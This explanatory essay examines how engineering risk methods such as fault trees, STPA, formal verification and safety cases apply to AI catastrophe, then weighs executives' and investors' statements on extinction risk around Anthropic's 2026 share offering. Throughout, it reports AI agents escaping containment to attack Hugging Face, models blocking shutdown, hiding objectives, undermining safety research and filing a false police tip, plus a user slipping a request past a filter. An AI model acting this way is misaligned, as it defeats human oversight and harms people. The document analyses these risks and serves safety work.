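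### A fault tree for a cooling system

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Suppose a reactor overheats if its normal cooling and backup cooling both fail. The backup has two pumps, and either one is enough, but both run on the same emergency power supply.

| Failure | How often |
|---|---|
| Normal cooling stops | once in 10 years |
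| Backup pump A does not start | 1 time in 100 |
| Backup pump B does not start | 1 time in 100 |
| Emergency power does not start | 1 time in 1,000 |

If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. The backup fails if both pumps fail or the power fails, which happens about 1.1 times in 1,000. Multiplying by the 0.1 failures of normal cooling per year gives 0.00011 accidents per year, or about one every 9,000 years.

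The owner can now compare improvements. A third pump would reduce the risk only to one accident in 10,000 years, because the power supply would still be the weak point. A second, independent power supply would reduce it to one in 99,000 years. The second power supply would still be the better purchase if the pumps failed twice as often as the owner assumed and the power failed half as often. The model can therefore be useful even with inaccurate inputs, as long as they aren't off by much more than a factor of two.

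### The same steps for loss of control

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. The catastrophe can happen only if all six of the tree's conditions hold. The table lists each condition with the data an engineer would ask for.

| Condition | Data needed | What exists |
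|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence | How far AI can improve AI before chips or ideas run out | Past data that fit both an explosion and a slowdown |
| Someone builds the AI that starts the process | Which projects could do it, and when | Partial evidence, since leading companies already use AI in their own research |
| Containment fails | Escapes by systems of this strength, and the number of opportunities they had | A few incidents with much weaker systems |
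| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | The share of trained systems with dangerous goals | Tests of behaviour, but no agreed measure of goals |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | How often a system with unsafe goals abandons them | Opposing arguments |
| Nothing deters it | Which threats would still affect a system stronger than humanity | Opposing arguments |

Barrett and Baum did not put numbers in the tree because many of the inputs were highly uncertain and estimating them properly would have taken much more research. AI has advanced a great deal since 2016, but most of the entries in the last column would still prevent an engineer from doing the calculation.

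Even actual incidents are hard to use for estimating failure rates. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but an engineer would probably count one containment failure rather than 700, because the agents had been in contact with one another. The failure would have a shared cause, as when one dead power supply stops two pumps. Calculating a rate also requires the number of similar test runs in which no agent escaped.

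Shared causes also matter for the rest of the tree. An AI that is good at hiding its goals from its developers may also be good at getting out of a restricted computer system. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when they are independent and 10% of the time when the same skill defeats both. A tree with six conditions has 15 pairs that might be linked this way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models assume their inputs are independent, although there is rarely a good reason to.

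An engineer would also object that the tree covers only one route. It leaves out, for example, the possibility that people gradually hand decisions to AI systems and later can't take them back. In a cooling system, an engineer can trace the pipes and cables and be fairly sure of having found the main routes to failure. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is much harder for AI. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with separate failure rates, as a power grid divides into generators and transformers, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

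The unquantified tree still has some use. All six conditions must hold, so reliably preventing any one of them would close this route. Barrett and Baum also attach possible interventions to the tree, such as review boards for risky research and restrictions built into the AI. But without numbers, nobody can decide which intervention to pay for the way the reactor's owner did.

### Systems without a stated use

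The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the problem arises before anyone looks for failure rates, because a system meant to do everything has no defined scope, so nobody can design tests to show what it should and should not be used for. They call such systems "unscoped and thus unsafe" (quoted in Jaiswal, 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*). They want developers to build well-defined systems for particular purposes instead. They also trace the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on that history.

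In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed that developers of general AI systems write something like the operational design domain used for self-driving cars, which specifies the roads, speeds and weather that a car must handle. Assessors could then look for hazards in a specific setting. She also objected to treating alignment as the same thing as safety, because a system can do exactly what its developers intended and still hurt people.

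In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe conclude from real incidents that safety researchers also need to study the people and institutions around an AI system. An engineer would find this familiar, since an aircraft's safety also depends on its crew, maintenance and air traffic control.

The argument about scope is right about general certificates, since nobody can establish that a chatbot is "safe" without saying for whom and for what. But general-purpose products are common in engineering, and engineers can assess them for a particular use. The same type of computer chip can go into a toy and an aircraft, and the aircraft's certification covers the chip as it works there. A hospital could likewise assess a general language model for one task, such as summarising letters, with fixed inputs and a doctor who checks every summary. This approach fails for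 agents that companies connect to the internet and offer to anyone for any purpose, which is increasingly how they sell AI.

If nobody can test an unscoped system well enough to call it safe, nobody can test it well enough to calculate its chance of causing a catastrophe either. A critic who uses this argument to dismiss high estimates of the risk therefore has no better basis for a low one. In most safety-critical industries, a product that nobody knows how to test doesn't get approval.

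Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, doubts that tests alone could establish the safety of a large neural network for any use. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, but the next answer could still be wrong, because nothing connects one entry to another. We trust a pocket calculator after far fewer tests because we have a simple theory of how it multiplies, and the tests confirm the theory. Worden argues that a large neural network can have no such simple theory, because any theory of it would consist of billions of connection strengths.

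Worden is too pessimistic about ordinary performance. If a system passes 3,000 tests chosen at random from the tasks it will meet, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those tasks, even without a theory of how it works. But ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests, and the calculation no longer holds if the tasks change or someone searches for cases where the system fails. So Worden is right about the cases that matter most for catastrophe. He recommends putting the network inside a simpler system that engineers understand and that can reject any of the network's outputs.

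### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding landing legs as contact with the ground and shut off the engines. The legs, sensors and software all worked as specified, so a fault tree built from the failure rates of the legs and sensors would not have predicted the crash. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses cases like this to argue that many accidents come from poor control of the interactions between parts, even when no part fails.

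Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information each controller gets back. Analysts then go through every command and ask how it could lead to harm. For a command that shuts down an AI agent, they might list these cases:

- The operators don't send the command, because the agent's reports look normal.
- They send it while the agent is running a furnace, and the sudden stop causes an accident.
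- They send it too late, after the agent has handed its work to other agents.
- They restart the agent before anyone has found out what went wrong.

The analysts would also ask why a correct command might have no effect. The agent might block it to finish its task, as Omohundro predicted and as some models did in the shutdown experiments. The theoretical work is more useful in STPA than in a fault tree because an STPA analyst needs plausible ways for control to fail, and doesn't need to know what share of all possible reward functions would lead to them.

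STPA also suits AI better than component analysis because it doesn't require dividing a neural network into parts, and because it includes the people and organisations that Raji and Dobbe found missing. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company with an automatic filter and a team of human monitors. A user disguises a request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, the filter lets it through, and the human override comes too late. The analysis leads directly to things the company can change, such as how quickly the monitors see a suspicious request.

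STPA has two important limits. It gives no probabilities, so a regulator can't use it to compare the risk with a numerical threshold. It can also miss interactions that the diagram leaves out. For example, a diagram of OpenAI's cybersecurity test as designed would have shown no connection between the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face together. Analysts can ask what would happen if any two parts were connected, but the number of cases then grows very quickly.

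### What the containment theorem rules out

Impossibility proofs are the theoretical risk models furthest from this kind of work. The best known is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues first circulated in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021. They define containment as a procedure that stops a program whenever running it would harm people and otherwise lets it run. Their proof uses the same argument as Melo and colleagues, with a harmful ending in place of a well-behaved one. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people only if T finishes, so a perfect checker for harm would also reveal whether T ever finishes, which no procedure can do for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run,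 including some that harm people, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

The proof is correct, but it defines containment more strictly than safety requires. Under its definition, the procedure must stop every harmful program and never stop a harmless one. Suppose a checker rejects the program built from T without running it, because it contains a harmful instruction. If T would have run forever, the checker has stopped a harmless program, but nobody has been harmed. Engineers routinely accept this kind of error. Railway signals turn red when their own circuits fail, which delays some trains unnecessarily but is much better than letting trains proceed when the signal can't detect danger. No theorem rules out a checker that works the same way, approving only the programs it can prove safe.

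Undecidability also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that every attempt to solve the halting problem must fail on infinitely many inputs, but that an algorithm can still give correct answers for some. For example, a program that only prints one word will clearly halt.

Alfonseca and colleagues' illustration has since become a good example of this. They discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody could rule out a better one, because about 40 other programs had not been proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled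 the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Six-state programs give less reason for optimism, because the record holder in 2010 ran for more than 10^36,534 steps.

Engineers use formal verification to prove that a particular program has a particular property. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and would be unusable for a superintelligence. This was too pessimistic about ordinary software even at the time. In 2009, a research team in Australia had completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification says. The work took about 20 person-years, so the labor required limits the method's use, but undecidability did not prevent the proof.

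Proofs of this kind are about software that people can read line by line, and each concerns an exactly stated property, such as that a program never writes outside the memory it has been given. "Does not harm people" has no exact definition, and in practice this is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. Even if Turing's theorem were false, an engineer could not run a checker for harm until someone had defined harm in terms a computer can evaluate.

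Verification can still help with containment, because engineers can prove properties of the restricted environment instead of the AI running inside it. They might prove that a program in that environment can never open a network connection, whatever it computes. That would be a version of Worden's veto, and it would prevent escapes through faulty software, but it would not stop an AI from persuading a person to let it out.

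The theorem does rule out a universal scanner, a tool that could take any AI system and always determine correctly whether it will do harm. Every real tool must sometimes reject a safe system, give no answer or make a mistake. A developer who wants to prove that a system is safe therefore has to design it so that a proof is possible, and can't expect to add one after training.

### Where the numbers come from

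Several groups have tried to build the kind of risk model for AI that engineers use. The models differ mostly in how much of each number comes from measurement.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 22 language models on 94 kinds of risk, including loss of control and self-replication. Its results are empirical, but they measure how often a model gives a bad response in a test, not how often an accident happens. They also depend on whether the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. When the researchers used known tricks for doing this on basic safety questions, the share of attacks that succeeded rose several-fold or more for Meta's Llama models, while for Claude models it barely changed and sometimes fell. A fault tree requires estimates of how often people will try such tricks and what happens if one works, and a benchmark can't provide either.

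SaferAI, the organisation where most of Touzet's co-authors work, tries to connect test scores to actual damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack. It estimates the yearly damage from each type by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $50,000 of damage, for a total of $5 million a year. If AI raises each of the four quantities by half, the total rises about fivefold, to about $25 million.

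The starting values, for attackers who make little or no use of AI, come from threat reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed each model. The estimates of AI's effect rely on judgement. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine looked at test tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated how much an AI that could solve each one would help an attacker. This took so much work that they covered only one type of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other types of attack, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

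In the ransomware model, where Claude's estimates could be compared with those of human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its quantities together, the total would be too low by a factor of 37 if three of the four were each 70% too low. In the full model, the human and simulated experts' estimates of the added risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The human experts were also sometimes inconsistent, and one gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it.

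Seven of the nine models showed a higher risk with the AI systems of late 2025, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. This is the right advice, and it means that their models do not yet meet the engineers' last requirement. Unlike with models of extinction, people can compare these forecasts with next year's losses, because cyberattacks happen every day. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that this will get harder once most attackers use AI, because nobody will be able to observe what attacks would have looked like without it.

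Wisakanto and colleagues cover a much wider range of harms and ask for less precision. Their method adapts probabilistic risk assessment by replacing failure rates with bands. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, assessors choose from six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine levels of likelihood. They estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. They must also record their evidence and assumptions, so readers can see which step to dispute.

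Test results can inform the first of these probabilities, but the other two are mostly expert judgement. Using bands is a sensible way to acknowledge this, though it doesn't remove the problem. If each of the three probabilities could vary tenfold, their product could vary a thousandfold, which may cover most of the scale. Assessors can use data to narrow the bands for familiar harms such as fraud, but for loss of control they do the same arithmetic as Carlsmith, with better documentation.

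A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so the developer must at least name a use. Much of the evidence can come from real tests, but the weak point is the inference from the test results to the claim. Touzet and colleagues point out that people writing safety cases often replace a claim they can't test with a related one they can. For example, a developer might want to claim that a model will never sabotage its monitoring, but show only that it didn't do so in a set of tests staged to tempt it.

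Some researchers attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case. A case that rests on 20 independent claims, each 99% certain, is only 82% certain as a whole. For the whole case to be 99% certain, each claim would have to be about 99.95% certain, and no one has evidence that good for claims about a model's goals. Touzet and colleagues report a more general objection from Leveson, that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe. A company could do this by paying a separate team to attack its safety case and using the team's successes as data.

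*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, is the furthest of these models from safety engineering, although it describes itself as a failure-mode analysis of extinction. In a standard failure-mode analysis, analysts score each way a part can fail by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and use the scores to decide what to fix first. The paper gives no such scores and no probability of extinction, and it states that it is not a standard analysis. It defines the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as G = C(AI) − C(control), but acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula adds nothing to the description in words.

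The rest of the paper is more useful. It separates the steps from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe, including the spread of the damage, the failure of people to intervene and the failure to recover, and it calls for separate evidence for each step. Leaving the later steps blank, as Barrett and Baum did ten years earlier, is more honest than filling them with guesses. The earliest steps don't have to stay blank, because AI companies run huge numbers of tests on their agents. If they published how many runs they had made, under what restrictions, and how many runs ended with an agent getting out, engineers would have their first real failure rate for containment.

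## What executives and investors say about existential risk

Few people have read Carlsmith's premises or Turner's theorems, and most hear about existential risk through risk narratives, which are public accounts of AI's dangers that speakers use to persuade. In the autumn of 2026, the best-known speakers were executives and politicians with a lot of money or power at stake, and their critics attacked their motives at least as often as their reasoning.

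### Warnings before a share sale

In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO) at the time. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He still thought its safety work was sincere, but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. Alexander points out that Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars by resigning, so greed is a poor explanation for his warning.

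Within days, his former chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a devoted group. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This warning is easier to check than a P(doom) because it has a date and describes an observable event, but he gives no probability for it and no calculation behind the 6–12 months.

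Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in a pause because he thought models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

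Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, and that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf's main objection doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere, because he asks whether an industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

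President Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he called himself "the Hoax Buster" on his Truth Social network and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. His interest was political, since he had staked much of his economic message on the AI boom and on staying ahead of China, and he promised not to "stifle growth".

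The Trump administration's actions were less dismissive. On 29 September, Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This doesn't show that Trump changed his mind, because a government can want auditors for reasons unrelated to extinction.

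### Huang's zero

Jensen Huang was chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, until Nvidia announced his resignation in November. In a CBS interview in September, he called predictions of catastrophe by 2030 "irresponsible" and said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end that year. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang also considered concerns about AI safety legitimate. He said companies should prevent practical harms by putting engineers to work on safety and verification, but that doomsday predictions had no basis in science. Nvidia has a financial interest in the debate, since a slowdown in AI development would probably reduce orders for its chips.

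Days later, on Ezra Klein's podcast, Huang attacked the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. He said it was "not grounded on research" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He has a point, and Hinton would largely agree. Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had told CNN that such estimates amount to a "wild guess".

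But Huang's own figure has no research behind it either. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million deaths on average, so someone who can't tell 0% from 0.1% can't use the number to dismiss the subject. Huang's figure was also for 2030 only, and many of the people he was criticising worry about a longer period.

Huang told CBS that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Amodei could say the same, but the two disagree about whether AI companies are already going too fast. Evidence about monitoring, containment and the pace of AI research is more relevant to that question than either man's guess about existential risk.

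### What Anthropic told investors

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a prospectus on a form called an S-1. Anthropic's became public on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts the risk section at about 30% of the filing's 240,000 words.

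Very little of the 90 pages on risk in Anthropic's SEC filing concerns extinction. The rest covers competition, lawsuits, the company's dispute with the Pentagon, possible nationalisation and Amodei's reputation. Passages quoted by Nolan and in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also show that the wording is more definite for more ordinary harms.

| Subject | What Anthropic commits itself to |
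|---|---|
| Existential risk | "Concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, about advanced AI without proper safeguards |
| AI acting against human intentions | "There is a risk" that systems take harmful actions at scale on their own |
| Weapons | Its best models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons |
| Safeguards | They are incomplete, and people or models "have been" able to get around them |

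In the first row, Anthropic reports that other people are worried, without saying that it is worried itself. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He writes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He is right about the wording, since someone who read only that sentence would not guess that the chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%.

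Some less quotable passages are more worrying. Anthropic warns that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or tamper with the training of its successors. It adds that models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". An engineer could act on this warning, because a company whose instrument for measuring a hazard gets worse as the hazard grows needs a second instrument that doesn't depend on the first.

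The company also warns that a catastrophic AI incident might cause losses that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, has "sufficient capacity" to cover. This warning concerns disasters that people survive, since extinction would leave no one to compensate. Uninsured losses could fall on the victims, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has $10 billion of insurance and causes $3 trillion of damage. Even if the victims received the company's full value and the insurance payout, they would still bear almost $2 trillion of the loss.

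Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, makes the related criticism that the prospectus covers harms only as potential costs to Anthropic, as prospectuses are supposed to, and omits the harm the company's products might do to everyone else. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of people losing their skills because of it. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which could draw on a register of 103 AI risks. He created the register, so he also has a small stake in the matter.

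### Why the sentence is weak evidence of belief

US securities rules require a company to describe the important factors that make its shares a risky investment. If a prospectus contains a materially false statement or leaves out an important fact, people who bought the shares can sue. These disclosures therefore serve partly as legal protection, because an investor who loses money will find it hard to argue that the company hid a danger it had described. Companies have reason to add a sentence about even a remote danger, because leaving it out could be very expensive.

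Anthropic had a particular reason to mention extinction in its prospectus. Its chief executive and staff had talked about the risk in public for years, so leaving it out would have looked like concealment. The company also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

As a hypothetical example, lawyers might include the sentence 99% of the time if a company's managers believed in the risk and 90% of the time if they did not. Finding the sentence should then raise a reader's estimate that the managers believe in the risk from 50% to about 52%. By the same reasoning, the cautious wording that annoys Mowshowitz is weak evidence that the managers don't believe in the risk.

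The State of AI argues that the filing means more than earlier warnings did, because talking about existential risk had been easy and good for Anthropic's brand, whereas in a risk factor management states what it believes could go wrong under legal liability. This is right about some of the statements. A company takes a legal risk if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility, so the past-tense admissions, such as those about safeguards and weapons, are fairly good evidence. But because almost anything "could" happen one day, liability does little to limit claims of that kind.

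### How the offering went

Investors had three weeks to read Anthropic's prospectus and still bought about 980 million shares at $83 each. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, surpassing the record $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

| Date | Price of one share |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
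| 19 November, highest | $114.99, which valued the company at over $2 trillion |
| 19 November, close | just over $97 |
| 24 November, lowest | $75.61 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 |

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that major US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day of trading because of worries about AI's outlook. Protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters the same day. The following Tuesday, the shares fell below the offer price before the market opened (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). Faridi (2026) gives that day's closing price in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*.

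These prices don't provide a market estimate of existential risk. Investors couldn't collect on a correct bet on extinction. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would reduce the expected value of almost every investment by about 1% a year, so it would give investors little reason to prefer a supermarket to an AI company. Anthropic's shares lost about 16% between the close on the first day and the close on the following Tuesday, and an effect of 1% a year would be too small to detect among movements of that size.

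### What worries investors instead

For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, an Axios article published two months before the offering, Peck (2026) asked people in finance about the warnings from Anthropic's staff. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. He said they weren't looking at whether a company might end civilization, and that the question didn't necessarily come up in meetings.

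Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might help AI companies. He reasoned that if AI is dangerous enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves, so spending that was optional becomes compulsory. He added that a company wants attention while it is presenting itself to investors before an IPO.

The investor Paul Kedrosky described investors' opinions as "all over the map". Some feared that talk of doom would encourage the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of Siebert, found it "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the danger, but he worried far more about operational and security failures. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

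Anthropic has already had failures closer to Malek's example than to extinction. According to ABC News, police in Philadelphia said one of its models had submitted a false tip in a murder investigation in July. Malek's concern is also the easiest of these to reconcile with safety engineering, because faulty updates and false tips happen often enough that people can count them.

Four people are too few to represent all investors, but what they describe fits investors' incentives. An investor with $10,000 in Anthropic can lose all of it if the company fails, but selling the shares would do almost nothing to protect them from a catastrophe that affects everybody. Investors' lack of interest in extinction is therefore not evidence that extinction is unlikely.

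### Whether the warnings are hype

Cynics say AI companies try to make their products seem more capable by warning that they could kill everyone. Huang has suggested something similar, that some of the talk is meant to generate business for the cybersecurity industry. Alexander calls such stories "clearly false". He replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

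Alexander's second reply is the strongest. Besides the 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky, he cites a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, hoped that competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy adviser, and Hedley outlined to OpenAI's executives how a coalition of AI companies might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. The plan to pace the frontier looks a lot like this, and Amodei can't have invented it in 2017 to sell shares in Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

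This shows that the belief is old, but marketing may still have influenced when and how prominently Anthropic repeated it, since sincere beliefs are often also good for business.

Outside experts are useful evidence for the same reason. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, now campaigns about it too. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. Surveys of researchers support Hinton and Bengio's concern, though they have the same problems with wording and nonresponse as all such surveys.

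Alexander's third reply goes too far, at least about hype. Singh, who analyses technology companies, thought the warnings were good for Anthropic, so using them to attract investors would not have been obviously stupid. But the warnings also helped to provoke a president who could damage the company, and some investors feared he would. The warnings could have helped or hurt Anthropic's business, which makes a carefully planned hype campaign less likely but does not rule it out.

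If Anthropic were using extinction risk to attract investors, the document written for them would probably also feature it prominently. Mowshowitz found it played down there. Lawyers' preference for cautious wording may explain some of that, but the finding is still modest evidence against the hype explanation.

A late-November report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, fits the explanation even less well. Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might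 slow down or hold back.

Employees who own shares have little to gain from telling reporters that their company's product is too dangerous to sell, because such a product earns nothing. The story could still make the company look impressively far ahead. It is better evidence of what employees believe than of how dangerous the models are, because readers can't inspect the models. "Many" employees could also mean a few dozen people or most of the staff.

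### Whether they distract from present harms

Another explanation is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI companies are already causing. *"AI safety" is AI hype* (Emily Bender, 2024) made this charge in response to an open letter that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others had signed, and argued that policymakers were "dangerously distracted". Alexander describes the theory as a competition for newspaper space, in which coverage of extinction takes space from coverage of plagiarism or water use.

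The claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms is partly testable. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then measured how concerned people were about different harms. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the bigger concern.

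Worrying more about one danger, then, doesn't seem to make the general public worry less about another. But a few headlines in a survey influence people much less than years of news coverage, and the experiments did not measure what legislators do. A parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so hearings on existential risk could displace hearings on present harms. Researchers could test the stronger form of Bender's charge by counting hearings, bills and enforcement actions about present harms before and after existential risk became prominent.

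Chakravorti's complaint that the prospectus omits deskilling is weak evidence that talk of extinction distracts from other harms. The prospectus does mention extinction, but only in a few lines. Most of the space goes to harms that could cost Anthropic money, and the company would have had the same reason to concentrate on those if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

### Whether they are an attempt at regulatory capture

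Trump has asked why AI bosses would ever want to be regulated (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). One answer from economists is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. For example, a required audit that cost $50 million a year would equal about 0.3% of Anthropic's $16.2 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, but it could bankrupt a small competitor.

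Huang suspected that AI leaders wanted a different benefit, relief from existing laws. He said they were "not asking for more laws". He is partly right. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. But Amodei is also asking for more laws. In November he proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, accept tests and audits, give evaluators a place inside the company, obey speed limits that rule out full recursive self-improvement, and pace their progress. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

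Regulatory capture and sincere concern are hard to tell apart here because either motive would lead a leading company to propose a slowdown that applies to everyone. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and AI advances almost as quickly without it. If every company slows down together, the risk falls and the leading company stays ahead. Amodei openly lists as an advantage of his plan that companies could do the work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

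A company's actions against its own commercial interest are more informative than its statements. Anthropic let METR's staff in before any law required it, and they concluded that its models might already have crossed one of its own warning thresholds, a finding with little marketing value. Amodei also says, by his own account only, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it won't take the later steps unless the whole industry does. By his reading, the company also makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Amodei asked legislators to limit recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the limit binds everyone, but an investor would be right to conclude that Anthropic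 does not intend to stop first.

The details of a bill would be a better test of regulatory capture than an essay. Rules that exempted small developers and put the heaviest duties on the company with the strongest models would hurt Anthropic most, so its support for them would be hard to explain as self-interest.

### When a speaker's motive matters

None of these explanations would make the warnings false. Even if Amodei had written about the Hugging Face attack only to raise the share price, the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face. Anyone can read METR's investigation and decide whether a stronger swarm could do more damage. Huang's interest in selling chips also has no bearing on whether any research supports Hinton's 10% figure.

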